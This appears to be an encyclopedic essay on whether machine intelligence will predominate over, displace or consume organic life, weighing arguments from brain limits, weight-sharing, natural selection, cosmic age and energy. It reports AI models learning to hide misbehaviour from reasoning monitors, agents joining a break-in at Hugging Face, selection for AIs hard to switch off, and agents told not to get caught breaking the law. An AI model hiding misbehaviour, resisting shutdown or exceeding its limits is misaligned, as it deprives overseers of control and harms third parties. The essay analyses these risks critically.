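# Organic or silicon-based intelligence in the long-run future, and whether machines would consume living matter

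## What "organic", "silicon-based" and "dominated" mean

Organic intelligence runs on carbon-based living tissue, such as the brain of a human or a crow. Silicon-based intelligence, also called machine intelligence, runs on manufactured hardware, today mostly silicon chips. Several scientists and philosophers have argued that over thousands to billions of years, most intelligence will come to run on machines. Some add that the machines would use up the matter, energy and habitat that life depends on, and a few argue that they would consume living things outright.

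The idea is older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). Before the 1980s, Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote in the Time magazine essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* that the next intelligent species was more likely to be made of silicon than of flesh and blood. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, the cosmologist Martin Rees (2015) expressed a similar expectation in the terms now commonly used, contrasting "wet" organic brains with silicon-based computers.

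### Silicon chips and silicon organisms

Astrobiologists, who study the possibility of life beyond Earth, instead use "silicon-based life" to mean an organism whose molecules use silicon where ours use carbon. The German astrophysicist Julius Scheiner proposed such life in 1891, and science fiction writers took up the idea. In *Why Silicon-based Aliens Would Rather Eat Our Cities Than Us*, the science journalist Bruce Dorminey interviewed the NASA astrochemist Max Bernstein, who could believe in silicon artificial intelligence but did not expect to meet silicon-based apes.

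The chemistry explains his doubt. *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life* (Petkowski, Bains and Seager, 2020) found no environment in which life built mainly on silicon is plausible. Carbon atoms bond to each other about as strongly as they bond to oxygen (346 against 358 kilojoules per mole), and long carbon chains survive in water and air. Silicon atoms bond to each other much more weakly than they bond to oxygen (222 against 452), so silicon chains tend to react and the silicon ends up bound to oxygen. Disilane, a molecule of two silicon atoms and six hydrogens, catches fire by itself in air at 0 °C, while ethane, its carbon counterpart, can sit mixed with oxygen at 200 °C without reacting. Carbon fully combined with oxygen is carbon dioxide, a gas that plants can take in, while silicon becomes silica, the solid in sand and quartz.

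Silicon also does not readily form double bonds, which are common in carbon biochemistry. Physics Today's *Imaginary futures* says the size of the silicon atom rules them out. Petkowski and colleagues do not rule them out, because chemists have made a few, most of them very unstable. They also found that more silicon compounds survive in concentrated sulfuric acid than in water, though they expect carbon to remain the main element of any life there.

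These objections do not apply to computers. A chip is a solid crystal made and sealed in a factory, and it needs no solvent or long-chain molecules. Furnaces can separate silicon from oxygen, which enzymes cannot do.

"Silicon-based" is best read as shorthand for any manufactured, non-living hardware. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of work by the philosopher Forrest Landry, gives two economic reasons why machine intelligence will probably run on silicon: the factories already exist and would be expensive to replace, and the raw material is cheap. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.) The summary adds that other compounds may take over later. It also uses "silica-based" where most people would write "silicon-based", although silica is the oxide and the working part of a chip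 is the purified element.

### Thinking and living

Intelligence and life are separate properties, so a forecast about one is not a forecast about the other. A computer virus copies itself without thinking. A data centre may think, depending on what one counts as thinking in a machine, but people have to build it, power it and replace its parts because it does not copy itself. Jastrow reported that John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, saw humans and computers as two living species in a partnership, in which humans would supply the electricity, the spare parts and the reproduction.

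Calling such a computer a living species stretches the usual definitions of life. Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, discusses a NASA panel's 1994 suggestion that life is a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". According to Benner, the panel used "self-sustaining" to mean that no intelligent keeper has to provide for the system. An organism can still need food, since nearly everything alive takes in something from outside. A data centre does not meet the definition because people have to provide for it.

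A self-sufficient machine economy would pass this test. In such an economy, machines would mine materials, generate power, and build and repair other machines without human labour. No single machine would need to copy itself. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) draws on Benner to distinguish being alive, a property of an individual, from life, a property of a whole system. A single rabbit is alive even though it cannot reproduce alone. Similarly, a mine, a smelter, a chip plant and a power station could together produce another set of the same facilities, though none could do so alone.

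Engineers have sketched such systems for decades. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a NASA conference paper, proposed a lunar factory that could build copies of itself, which could then do the same. The hard part is what engineers call closure. *Are self replicating machines feasible* explains that a fully closed factory has to make all of its own components and all the tools that make them. If one part must come from elsewhere, the system still depends on whoever supplies it.

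*The industrial explosion* argues that robot factories could replicate themselves about once a year, given full automation of mental work and present physical technology. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on US industry to estimate a similar doubling time for a fully automated economy. Both estimates are projections for an economy that does not yet exist.

Whether such an economy would be alive depends on the definition. NASA's definition requires a chemical system, which seems to exclude it. Stepney requires a living being to produce and maintain itself, pursue its own goals and keep adapting to a changing environment, and a machine economy might do all of this. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, whom Stepney discusses, held that no machine could be an organism, because the causes of a machine's parts always lie outside it. For the future of organic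 life, whether machines count as alive matters less than whether they would keep running after people stopped tending them.

### Three measures of dominance

"Dominate" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean doing most of the thinking, using most of the energy and matter, or having control, which is the power to decide what happens. Rees uses more than one of these meanings, writing both about how much thinking machines will do and about whose actions will most drastically change the world. He gives no figures for either.

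The measures can diverge widely, as in Rees's own example of a "hyper computer" so good at prediction that its controller could dominate international finance and strategy. Suppose that this computer does more thinking than all human brains together. Machines would then dominate by share of thinking, but their share of energy and matter might be tiny, because the computer fills a few buildings while forests, oceans and farms cover the planet. A person would still be in control, at least for as long as the computer does what its owner tells it.

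The share of thinking is also the hardest of these to measure. A count of arithmetic operations would have put machines ahead of people long ago, and a count of scientific theories would give a different date. Rees expects machines to surpass people by any definition of thinking. That may be true in the very long run, but a forecast for a particular century has to specify how thinking is measured.

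The organic share of thinking can also fall without leaving any organic mind worse off. If organic minds do as much thinking as they ever did, and machines elsewhere do a thousand times as much, the organic share drops to about a thousandth.

### Predominance, displacement, consumption

The forecasts divide into three claims. The weakest is that machine intelligence will predominate, by whichever measure the writer has in mind. A stronger claim is that machines will displace organic life, which will decline or disappear because machines have taken what it needs. The strongest is that machines will consume organic matter as fuel or raw material.

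Machines could predominate without displacing biological life. Centauri Dreams' *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures* (2020) describes a galaxy in which robots travel and settle while biological species stay in their home systems, perhaps on a few planets and moons and in space habitats. Machines dominate that galaxy in the sense that they occupy most of the territory and very likely do most of the thinking. Rees's forecast allows the same outcome, since he expects space to suit robotic builders better than the Earth's biosphere does.

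Displacement can also happen without consumption. "Substrate-needs convergence" is the claim that selection among machine parts will drive the environment toward what hardware needs and away from what living bodies need. In the version presented in *Substrate Needs Convergence* (WillPetillo, 2024), a self-sufficient machine ecosystem would in the long run make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. That would be the most complete form of displacement, and it would not require machines to extract any energy from plants or animals.

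*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* does take the last step, claiming that silica life "will definitely consume all carbon based life". The reason given is that the two contain some of the same kinds of atoms, which the machines could take, while nothing in the carbon-based ecosystem could eat the machines. This also depends on the atoms in living bodies being worth collecting when the same elements are available in air, water and rock.

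The claim that machines would consume living matter also needs to specify what they would consume and how much of it. Living matter is the bodies of all organisms now alive. "Organic matter" is wider and includes soil carbon and fossil fuels. A gas-fired power station that supplies a data centre already burns organic matter in this wider sense, but that is not evidence that machines are consuming living matter.

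### Competition, predation and side effects

Displacement can happen in several ways, though people often call them all "taking over". One is resource competition, in which two populations draw on the same limited supply, so each leaves less for the other. Two trees in a clearing compete for light, and the shorter one may die without the taller one ever touching it. The summary of Landry's work gives the closer example of humans outcompeting chimpanzees for resources, even though the two species are built in much the same way.

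Predation means that one population uses the bodies of another as its supply of energy or material. A predator has to get more from its prey than it uses in hunting. Indiana Public Media's *Dear A Moment of Science. Are aliens going to eat us?* gives the example of a lion, which uses a great deal of energy to run down a zebra but gets more back from the meal. Literary Hub's *Why Would Aliens Even Bother with Earth?* notes that an eater breaks its food down into amino acids, sugars and fatty acids and reuses them, so an alien could get nutrition from a human only if its biochemistry were very similar to ours. A machine would get no nutrition from a human this way, but that condition applies only to digestion. Wood gives off heat in any furnace, so a machine that burned forests for power would be a predator under this definition.

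Harm can also be a side effect, when one population damages another while doing something else. A mine can poison a river even if the miners want neither the fish nor the water. Preposterous Universe's *If Aliens Decided to Destroy Humanity, Could We Blame Them?* gives the example of humans, who are causing a mass extinction they could stop but don't, because stopping would slightly restrict how they live. In real cases the routes overlap. A farmer who clears a forest competes with its animals for land, accidentally kills some of them with machinery, and may eat others.

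### Hard cases

Whether an intelligence is organic or machine depends on what the thinking runs on, not on its origin, shape or chemical element. This definition is enough to classify some cases. For example, a computer with chips of carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms) is machine intelligence, even though it contains the element that life is based on and perhaps no silicon. According to the summary of Landry's work, such carbon hardware would be less toxic to living things but would still occupy space and use resources that they need.

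An organism engineered to compute would be organic. In 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter's team made a bacterium with a fully synthetic genome. Benner counted it as alive but saw little new in it, because the information in its DNA was natural and its cell casing came from an existing cell. An organism with a wholly new genome would be more novel, but it would still think with living tissue.

Neurons grown on a chip are harder to classify. Stepney's classification of natural and artificial life allows for mixtures, such as a robotic body with a neural brain. The cells do the thinking, so the intelligence is organic, but they depend on equipment and on someone to feed them, which reverses the roles in Kemeny's case. If vats of such neurons did most of the world's thinking after the last forest had gone, organic intelligence would predominate even though most organic life had disappeared.

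A brain with implants is organic as long as its tissue does most of the thinking. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, the physicist Frank Wilczek expects a long period of coexistence and says that people who use smart devices from childhood will be cyborgs from the start. Under the definition used here, they are still organic, because they think with their brains and use the devices as tools. If implants took over memory, then planning, then speech, the mind would gradually become silicon-based. Any exact date for that change would be arbitrary, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a mind's thinking happens in cells and how much in circuits.

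An uploaded mind, meaning a human mind copied from a brain into a computer, is machine intelligence, even if it remembers having a body. Jastrow returned to this possibility in a later book, and The New York Review of Books summarised his closing thought as a mortal "emptying" a lifetime's experience into a machine. Rees, in *Curtains For Us All?*, suggests that settlers on Mars, beyond the reach of regulators on Earth, might modify their genes, become cyborgs or even download themselves into machines. If most people eventually chose to upload themselves, machine intelligence would predominate and organic humans would dwindle. This would be displacement in the sense defined above only if the uploads then took what the remaining organic humans needed.

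## The arguments that machines will predominate

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than plants and animals. People kept and improved the machines that served them, and he thought this usefulness did for machines what natural selection does for living things. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

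Butler expected the machines to treat people well, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. "They cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep," he wrote. He thought machines might eventually reproduce without help, but only in the very remote future. Later writers have given four main arguments for his conclusion that machines will predominate, based on the physical limits of brains, the ease of copying software, natural selection, and the great age of the universe.

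### The limits of brains

Rees argues that "chemical and metabolic limits" restrict the size and speed of organic brains, and he suspects that humans are already close to those limits. He argues that computers have no such limits and that the time ahead is more than a million times longer than the timescale of technological change, so machines will come to do far more thinking than organic brains. Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio repeat the argument in the Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* and suggest that inorganic intelligence may overtake people within one or two more centuries.

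Neither article lists the limits, but some are well known. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, the body has to feed and cool the brain, and even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second. Electronic signals travel more than a million times faster, and a computer can grow by adding hardware. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, estimates that microprocessors operate a million to a billion times faster than neurons. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second of a conversation. But this comparison overstates machines' advantage, because each processor step does very little. Today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, need billions of steps to produce one word.

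Rees and Livio also argue that machines would do well in space. Organic life needs a planet's surface for the chemistry that gets it started, whereas an electronic mind needs neither liquid water nor air. They add that zero gravity may even suit machines better, especially for building very large structures. Machines in space could also have more energy for thinking, because the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Organisms on Earth have to share that fraction, while machines elsewhere could use the rest.

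One objection is that computers also have limits. They must get rid of heat, and their signals cannot travel faster than light. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cover the Earth's diameter. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that delay would feel like 12 hours, so a planet-sized computer would work more like many separate minds exchanging letters than like one mind. But Rees's conclusion requires only that machines' limits be well above those of brains, and many separate machines can contribute as much to the total amount of thinking as one large one.

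The argument is weaker on whether anyone would build all these machines, since a high limit on what is possible does not mean that anyone will approach it. Rees also compares computers with "human-type brains", but engineered tissue might escape some of the limits that a skull and a birth canal impose.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, bases his argument on how brains and computers store knowledge. An artificial neural network, such as a language model, stores what it has learned as weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers can run exactly the same model on different hardware. He calls such a model immortal because it survives the destruction of any one computer as long as the weights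 exist somewhere.

Hinton contrasts this with "mortal" computation. An analogue computer works with continuously varying quantities, such as voltages, and can save energy by exploiting the quirks of its own parts. The weights it learns then work only in that one piece of hardware, so the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Brains have the same problem. A newer analogue computer can acquire the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, a process Hinton describes as slow and painful.

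Digital copies have a faster way to share what they learn. Each copy studies different data and works out how it would change its weights, and then all the copies adopt the average of the changes. If one copy would raise a particular weight by 0.04 and another would leave it alone, both raise it by 0.02, so each learns from the other's data. Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than us.

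Hinton often expresses the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Unofficial notes on his lectures at Stellar Moments put a sentence at roughly 100 bits. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. That equals about ten billion sentences, which would take a person almost 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping.

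Hinton's figures vary between occasions. The lecture notes also give a version with a billion bits, which shortens the speech to about 19 months. The abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol describes digital systems as "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information, while Stellar Moments quotes him elsewhere as saying billions.

All these ratios compare bits sent, not knowledge gained. Suppose two copies start out identical and one of them reads a 100-bit sentence. It could send the other a trillion-bit update, but the other could calculate the same update from the sentence alone, so the update contains no more new information than the sentence. Sharing updates saves each copy from having to read everything. Ten thousand copies can study ten thousand different collections of text at once, and every copy benefits from all of them.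 The advantage over a single reader is therefore closer to the number of copies than to ten billion. That is still very large, and it fits Hinton's remark that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, raises the more practical objection that the language models people use today do not learn in real time. Their weights stay fixed between upgrades, and a chatbot seems to learn from a conversation because software stores the text and feeds it back in. Copies on different hardware can also give slightly different results, and their updates may push the same weight in opposite directions.

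This is a good objection to Hinton's image of 10,000 people who automatically know whatever any one of them learns. It is weaker against his argument about training, because developers routinely split the training data among many copies of a model and average the updates. Averaging resolves the conflicts, and small rounding differences do little harm.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may need computation that is inseparable from its hardware. If so, advanced machines could not pool their weights and would lose the advantage that Hinton describes. Such machines could still predominate for some other reason.

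At a conference in Geneva in April 2026, Hinton said that we don't know whether we can coexist with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is smarter than people. According to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026), he added that humans "still have a lot of control", but that there are very few examples of far more intelligent things letting far less intelligent things have freedom. In October, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he said he was warning of a serious possibility that AI will wipe out humanity, not predicting it. He compared the risk to that of a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board.

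Hinton also told a podcast in June that today's models are already conscious. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* describes him as very much an outlier on this point. The copying argument does not depend on his being right, since it concerns only what machines can learn. Consciousness matters more for whether a machine-dominated future would be good. Rees and Livio write that such a future would seem rather bleak if the machines had no inner life, and that we should welcome it if they did.

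### Selection among machines

Hinton thinks digital intelligences should be less prone to religion and war because they did not evolve. Other writers expect them to start evolving and base their forecasts on that.

The roboticist Hans Moravec called the shift from humans to machines a "genetic takeover", a phrase from a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith. According to *Memetic Takeover*, that book argued that the Earth had already been through several such takeovers. In each one, a new carrier of inherited information replaces an old one. *Human Culture* (Moravec 1989), like his book *Mind Children* (1988), applied the idea to the present. Humans once inherited little except genes, but now they also rely on a growing body of knowledge stored in libraries and computers. Machines do more of the work of maintaining that culture every year. Moravec expected that machines would eventually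 handle their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared the development of robots to the evolution of animals. He thought industrial machinery without computers behaved about as flexibly as a single-celled organism, and the best robots of the time resembled simple invertebrates. He expected reptile-like robots within a decade or so, followed over the next half century by robots that learn like mammals. He developed the forecast further in his book *Robot* (1999).

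This is a description of a handover, and it leaves open why the handover would go all the way. Natural selection could provide a reason. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it in 1970:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others.

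Biologists still argue about how general these conditions are, mostly because of random drift, but *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) calls them a generally accepted summary. None of them mentions DNA or living tissue. Neither does the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers any change in the trait between an individual and its successors.

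Suppose that half of all AI models are hard to switch off, and that these models leave three successors each while the others leave two. If the successors inherit the trait perfectly, the second term is zero and the first is 0.25 divided by 2.5, or 0.1, so the share of hard-to-stop models rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. After ten generations it is 98%, even if nobody wanted the trait and no model tried to acquire it.

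Today's AI systems meet all three conditions, at least in a weak sense. Companies build many different models, each new version takes data, designs or weights from earlier ones, and users adopt some models and abandon others. Selection also happens during training through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score on a training objective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on the most powerful systems.

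Uploaded human minds would meet the conditions more fully. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined uploading arriving before human-level AI. Anyone could then copy a skilled worker almost as easily as a file. If the worker earned $20 an hour and the hardware cost $5 an hour, people could profit by running more copies until competition between the copies pushed the wage down to nearly $5. A human who needed $10 an hour for food and rent could not live on that wage. People with savings or property might still do very well, because total wealth would rise.

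Selection would also favor minds that are willing to be copied and to accept hard or short lives, since one such mind may leave thousands of copies. Hanson therefore expected most uploads to value life even under those conditions. Machine intelligence would predominate in this economy, in both numbers and work done, although every mind in it began as a human one.

Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*, where "em" means an emulated mind. A critical review at Econlib grants his technological premise but finds the reasoning not very rigorous. The book's central model comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought populations grow until most people can barely survive. The review calls that model a "colossal failure" for biological humans, but accepts that it could work for minds that can be copied like software. An owner can make a copy quickly and profit from it at once, whereas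 humans take decades to raise a worker and can choose to have few children. The forecast still depends on an open market in copies, since a law limiting copying would keep wages up.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the same reasoning to artificial minds. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. In his example, some companies instruct their AI agents never to break the law, while others instruct theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second group's agents have more options and will generally do better, so other companies copy them. He adds that millions of AI generations could pass in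 one human lifetime, and that companies that kept slower, more expensive human workers would fall behind.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for selection (variation, inheritance and different rates of reproduction), but they reject the inference that selection will make AI selfish. Selection is usually blind in nature, but an intelligent breeder can also guide it. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet most are friendly because breeders kept aggressive dogs from having puppies. Boudry and Friederich define domestication as control over reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated. Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 on its own. He adds that competition can make products safer when customers care about safety, as it did with aircraft.

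Much depends on what the breeder can see. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that humans can select only "external and visible characters", and Hendrycks points out that an AI system can spread by merely appearing useful. Some evidence suggests that selecting on appearances causes trouble. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

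Domestication is also only a partial objection to the case for predominance. Cattle, pigs and other livestock now outweigh all wild mammals combined, because they are useful to the people who breed them. Obedient machines could likewise come to do most of the thinking and use most of the energy. The objection is stronger against the claim that machines will take control, though Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

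Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of what happens between these two extremes, when AI systems can partly look after themselves. In the model, a line of related AI systems shares weights and computers, so one failure can damage many of them at once. Humans can then choose which systems to restore. Helping people slows a line's growth in ordinary years, but it saves the line after such a failure if humans favour systems that have helped them. Selection can therefore favour helpfulness even if no AI system cares about people.

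In this model, Butler's hope requires that humans can tell helpful AI systems from unhelpful ones and that the systems continue to need human help. Selection for helpfulness disappears if machines become good enough at restoring themselves, or if a growing machine population spreads human help too thinly. People may also stop checking on AI systems, because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefits. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little for humans to survive. However, AI systems that cannot restore themselves never drive the human population to zero in the model, because a shrinking human population also weakens the machines. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet observed such a population.

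Rees and Livio, by contrast, write that posthuman evolution "will not involve natural selection", and that electronic civilisations might therefore lead quiet lives without expanding. That could be true of a single machine with no rivals, or of many machines under a common authority. It is harder to believe of machines that copy themselves, differ from each other and compete for limited materials, because such a population would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection even if an engineer had designed every member.

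### The age of the universe

The remaining argument concerns intelligence anywhere in the universe. Steven Dick, an astronomer and former NASA chief historian, set out an "intelligence principle" in a 2003 paper. It holds that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution, so societies will improve intelligence wherever they can. Some civilisations could be billions of years older than ours. If they have been improving their intelligence for that long, Dick argued, we may live in a "postbiological" universe, in which most intelligence is no longer biological.

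Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, which searches for signs of intelligence beyond Earth, similarly argues that a society that can build radio transmitters will probably build thinking machines within a few centuries. If those machines last much longer than that, any signal we pick up from another civilisation will probably come from machines.

If a technological society's biological phase lasts 300 years and its machine phase lasts a million, an astronomer who observes it at a random moment has only a 0.03% chance of finding it in its biological phase. Rees and Livio use the same reasoning when they say that we would be very unlikely to catch aliens in the "brief sliver of time" before they left organic bodies behind.

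These numbers assume that every society makes the transition. Suppose instead that only one society in a thousand does, and that the others stay biological and last 10,000 years each. Machines would then account for only about 9% of the combined lifetimes of all technological societies. Shostak's conclusion depends on how often societies make the transition and how long each kind lasts. Nobody has measured either in other civilisations, and the only technological society we know of, our own, is still biological.

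A further problem for Dick's principle is that people could have bred themselves for intelligence, as they bred dogs for friendliness, but have not. A society can value other things more than intelligence, or find the means of improving it unacceptable. A supporter could answer that societies that decline to improve intelligence will eventually lose out to those that improve it. But that reply relies on competition and selection, so the cosmic argument would then share the weaknesses of the argument from selection.

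The lack of any sign of aliens does not settle whether machines predominate. An expanding civilisation could cross the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed, so if long-lived machine civilisations were common and liked to expand, we might expect to have noticed one. Rees and Livio answer that electronic civilisations need not be expansionist. That may be right, but we could hardly tell a galaxy full of quiet machines from one with none. The cosmic argument can establish only that if machine civilisations are reasonably common and last far longer than biological ones, most technological civilisations existing at any moment will be machine civilisations.

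### The assumption that nobody stops it

All four arguments depend on nobody stopping the process. Rees treats the direction as settled and says that people disagree only about the speed. The copying argument requires someone to keep running the copies, and Dick and Shostak's argument requires many societies to make the transition. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent competition and thwart natural selection. Butler wanted people to destroy every machine at once, and added that if this had become impossible, the machines had already won.

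The best defence of the assumption is that the future is very long, and a ban on advanced AI would have to fail only once for machines to escape it. If a ban had a 1% chance of failing in each century, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. But a machine civilisation with a 1% chance of collapse per century would be just as unlikely to last 100,000 years, and Rees's forecast covers billions of years. To predominate for that long, machines would have to become much more durable than anything people have built, or recover from their collapses without help.

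By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the work of building AI. In June, according to a link in Big Technology, the AI company Anthropic said it was shipping eight times more code and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Lo and Zhao report that in September OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids move. They also describe a 2026 OpenAI test in which about 700 of about 1,200 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

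This evidence makes some of the premises more credible. Thousands of agents working on one problem show how cheaply a company can multiply a digital worker. If AI systems help write their successors, AI generations could become shorter, as Hendrycks expects. The break-in shows that developers cannot always keep their systems within the limits they set. Our society also seems to be following Shostak's timetable, since people have had radio for only about 130 years.

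But the amount of code a company ships doesn't measure how much its models have improved, and the figure comes from the company itself. Lo and Zhao note that humans still have considerable influence over which AI systems are deployed, funded and replicated, so people could still refuse to continue. The takeover Moravec described required machines to handle their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement. Writing code for the next model is a step towards self-improvement, but machines still depend on people for maintenance and reproduction.

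## The case for an organic or mixed future

Living things already maintain and reproduce themselves, and they use very little power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Two arguments for an organic future start from these facts, and a third concerns how a mind could survive in a universe that keeps getting colder. Other writers think people will improve their own brains or merge with machines. People could also decline to build successors at all.

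### Energy

The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf (2016) made the energy argument in his essay *Where Do Minds Belong?* He estimates, in a passage reproduced in Kanigan's *Miracle?* (2016), that running one uploaded person on the computers of the time would take about as much power as China's Three Gorges Dam generates. Uploading all 7.3 billion people then alive would take at least 140,000 petawatts, or about 800 times the sunlight that reaches the top of the Earth's atmosphere. That is about 19 gigawatts per mind, roughly a billion times what a brain uses.

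Scharf suggests that their energy use could send machine minds back to biology. According to the blog post *Where Will Our Intelligence Take Us, or Take Us Over?* (2016), a machine intelligence might absorb its makers and spread through its galaxy, then find that it wasted so much energy that it adopted an improved biological form. Its new bodies would need suitable environments again, so it might stop expanding and even abandon what it had built. Afflictor quotes him calling the result a "quieter but more efficient, organic existence". Scharf offers this as a possibility, and The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?* quotes him wondering whether biological intelligence is instead "a fleeting thing".

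Scharf's figure is for copying a brain, and the power needed depends on how detailed the copy must be. One standard model of a neuron takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations to simulate a millisecond of activity, while a simpler model takes 13, and nobody knows which level of detail a mind requires. The physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated the power at more than 10 terawatts, some 500 times Scharf's figure. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, criticised Krauss's estimate in the blog essay *Energetics of the brain and AI*.

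A machine can also do a brain's work without imitating neurons. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that time. A computer needs perhaps 100,000 operations, which use a ten-thousandth of a joule even on the older chips he describes.

Answering a question in writing is a fairer comparison. In 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle computers. That is 864 joules, or what a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a person would take five minutes to write the same reply, the brain alone would use about seven times as much energy as the machine. The estimate leaves out training, which takes far more energy than raising a child, but the developer can spread that energy over billions of replies. Long programming or research tasks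 also use much more than a typical request. Even so, the brain is far from a billion times as efficient as the machine at this task, and it may not be more efficient at all.

### How far brains and chips are from the limit

Physics sets a minimum for some of this energy use. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer erases it by setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the entropy of the cell (roughly, a measure of how many states it could be in) has fallen. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

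E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. This is Landauer's limit. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The table compares some real events with that limit. The biological figures are from Sandberg and are rounded. ATP is the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The chip figure comes from the advertised speed and power of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022.

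| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| A cell uses one ATP molecule | 10⁻¹⁹ | about 30 |
| A synapse passes on one signal | 10⁻¹⁴ | about 3 million |
| An AI chip does one 16-bit calculation | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | about 240 million |
| A neuron fires once | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 30 billion |

The chemistry inside cells comes remarkably close to the limit. Brains are harder to place, because a signal or a calculation may involve many bits, and no one has an agreed way to count them. Sandberg tried two methods. If a synapse does as much computing as a detailed simulation of it would, the brain uses only about seven times the minimum energy. If all that counts is the information that neurons lose as they fire, about one bit each time, it uses about 70 billion times the minimum. (Both results use the correct value of Landauer's limit. Sandberg's own figure for it was less than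 half as large.)

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is the same for flesh and silicon at any given temperature, but it falls as they get colder, which gives machines a possible advantage. A computer at 3 kelvins could in principle erase bits with a hundredth of the energy needed at body temperature, while living tissue can't function in such cold because it needs liquid water. On a warm planet, refrigeration would use up the energy saved, but a machine far from any star could lose its heat to the cold sky. Computers can also avoid some erasures by working reversibly, so that every step can be undone, though they still have to erase bits to correct errors.

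The return to biology that Scharf describes therefore depends on machines staying much less energy-efficient than living tissue for as long as they exist, and on energy being scarce enough for that to matter. It is doubtful that machines would stay so inefficient for billions of years. Energy scarcity is more plausible, since a growing population can use up any supply, but it would favor whatever uses the least energy per computation, whether or not it is alive.

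### Growing a mind instead of manufacturing one

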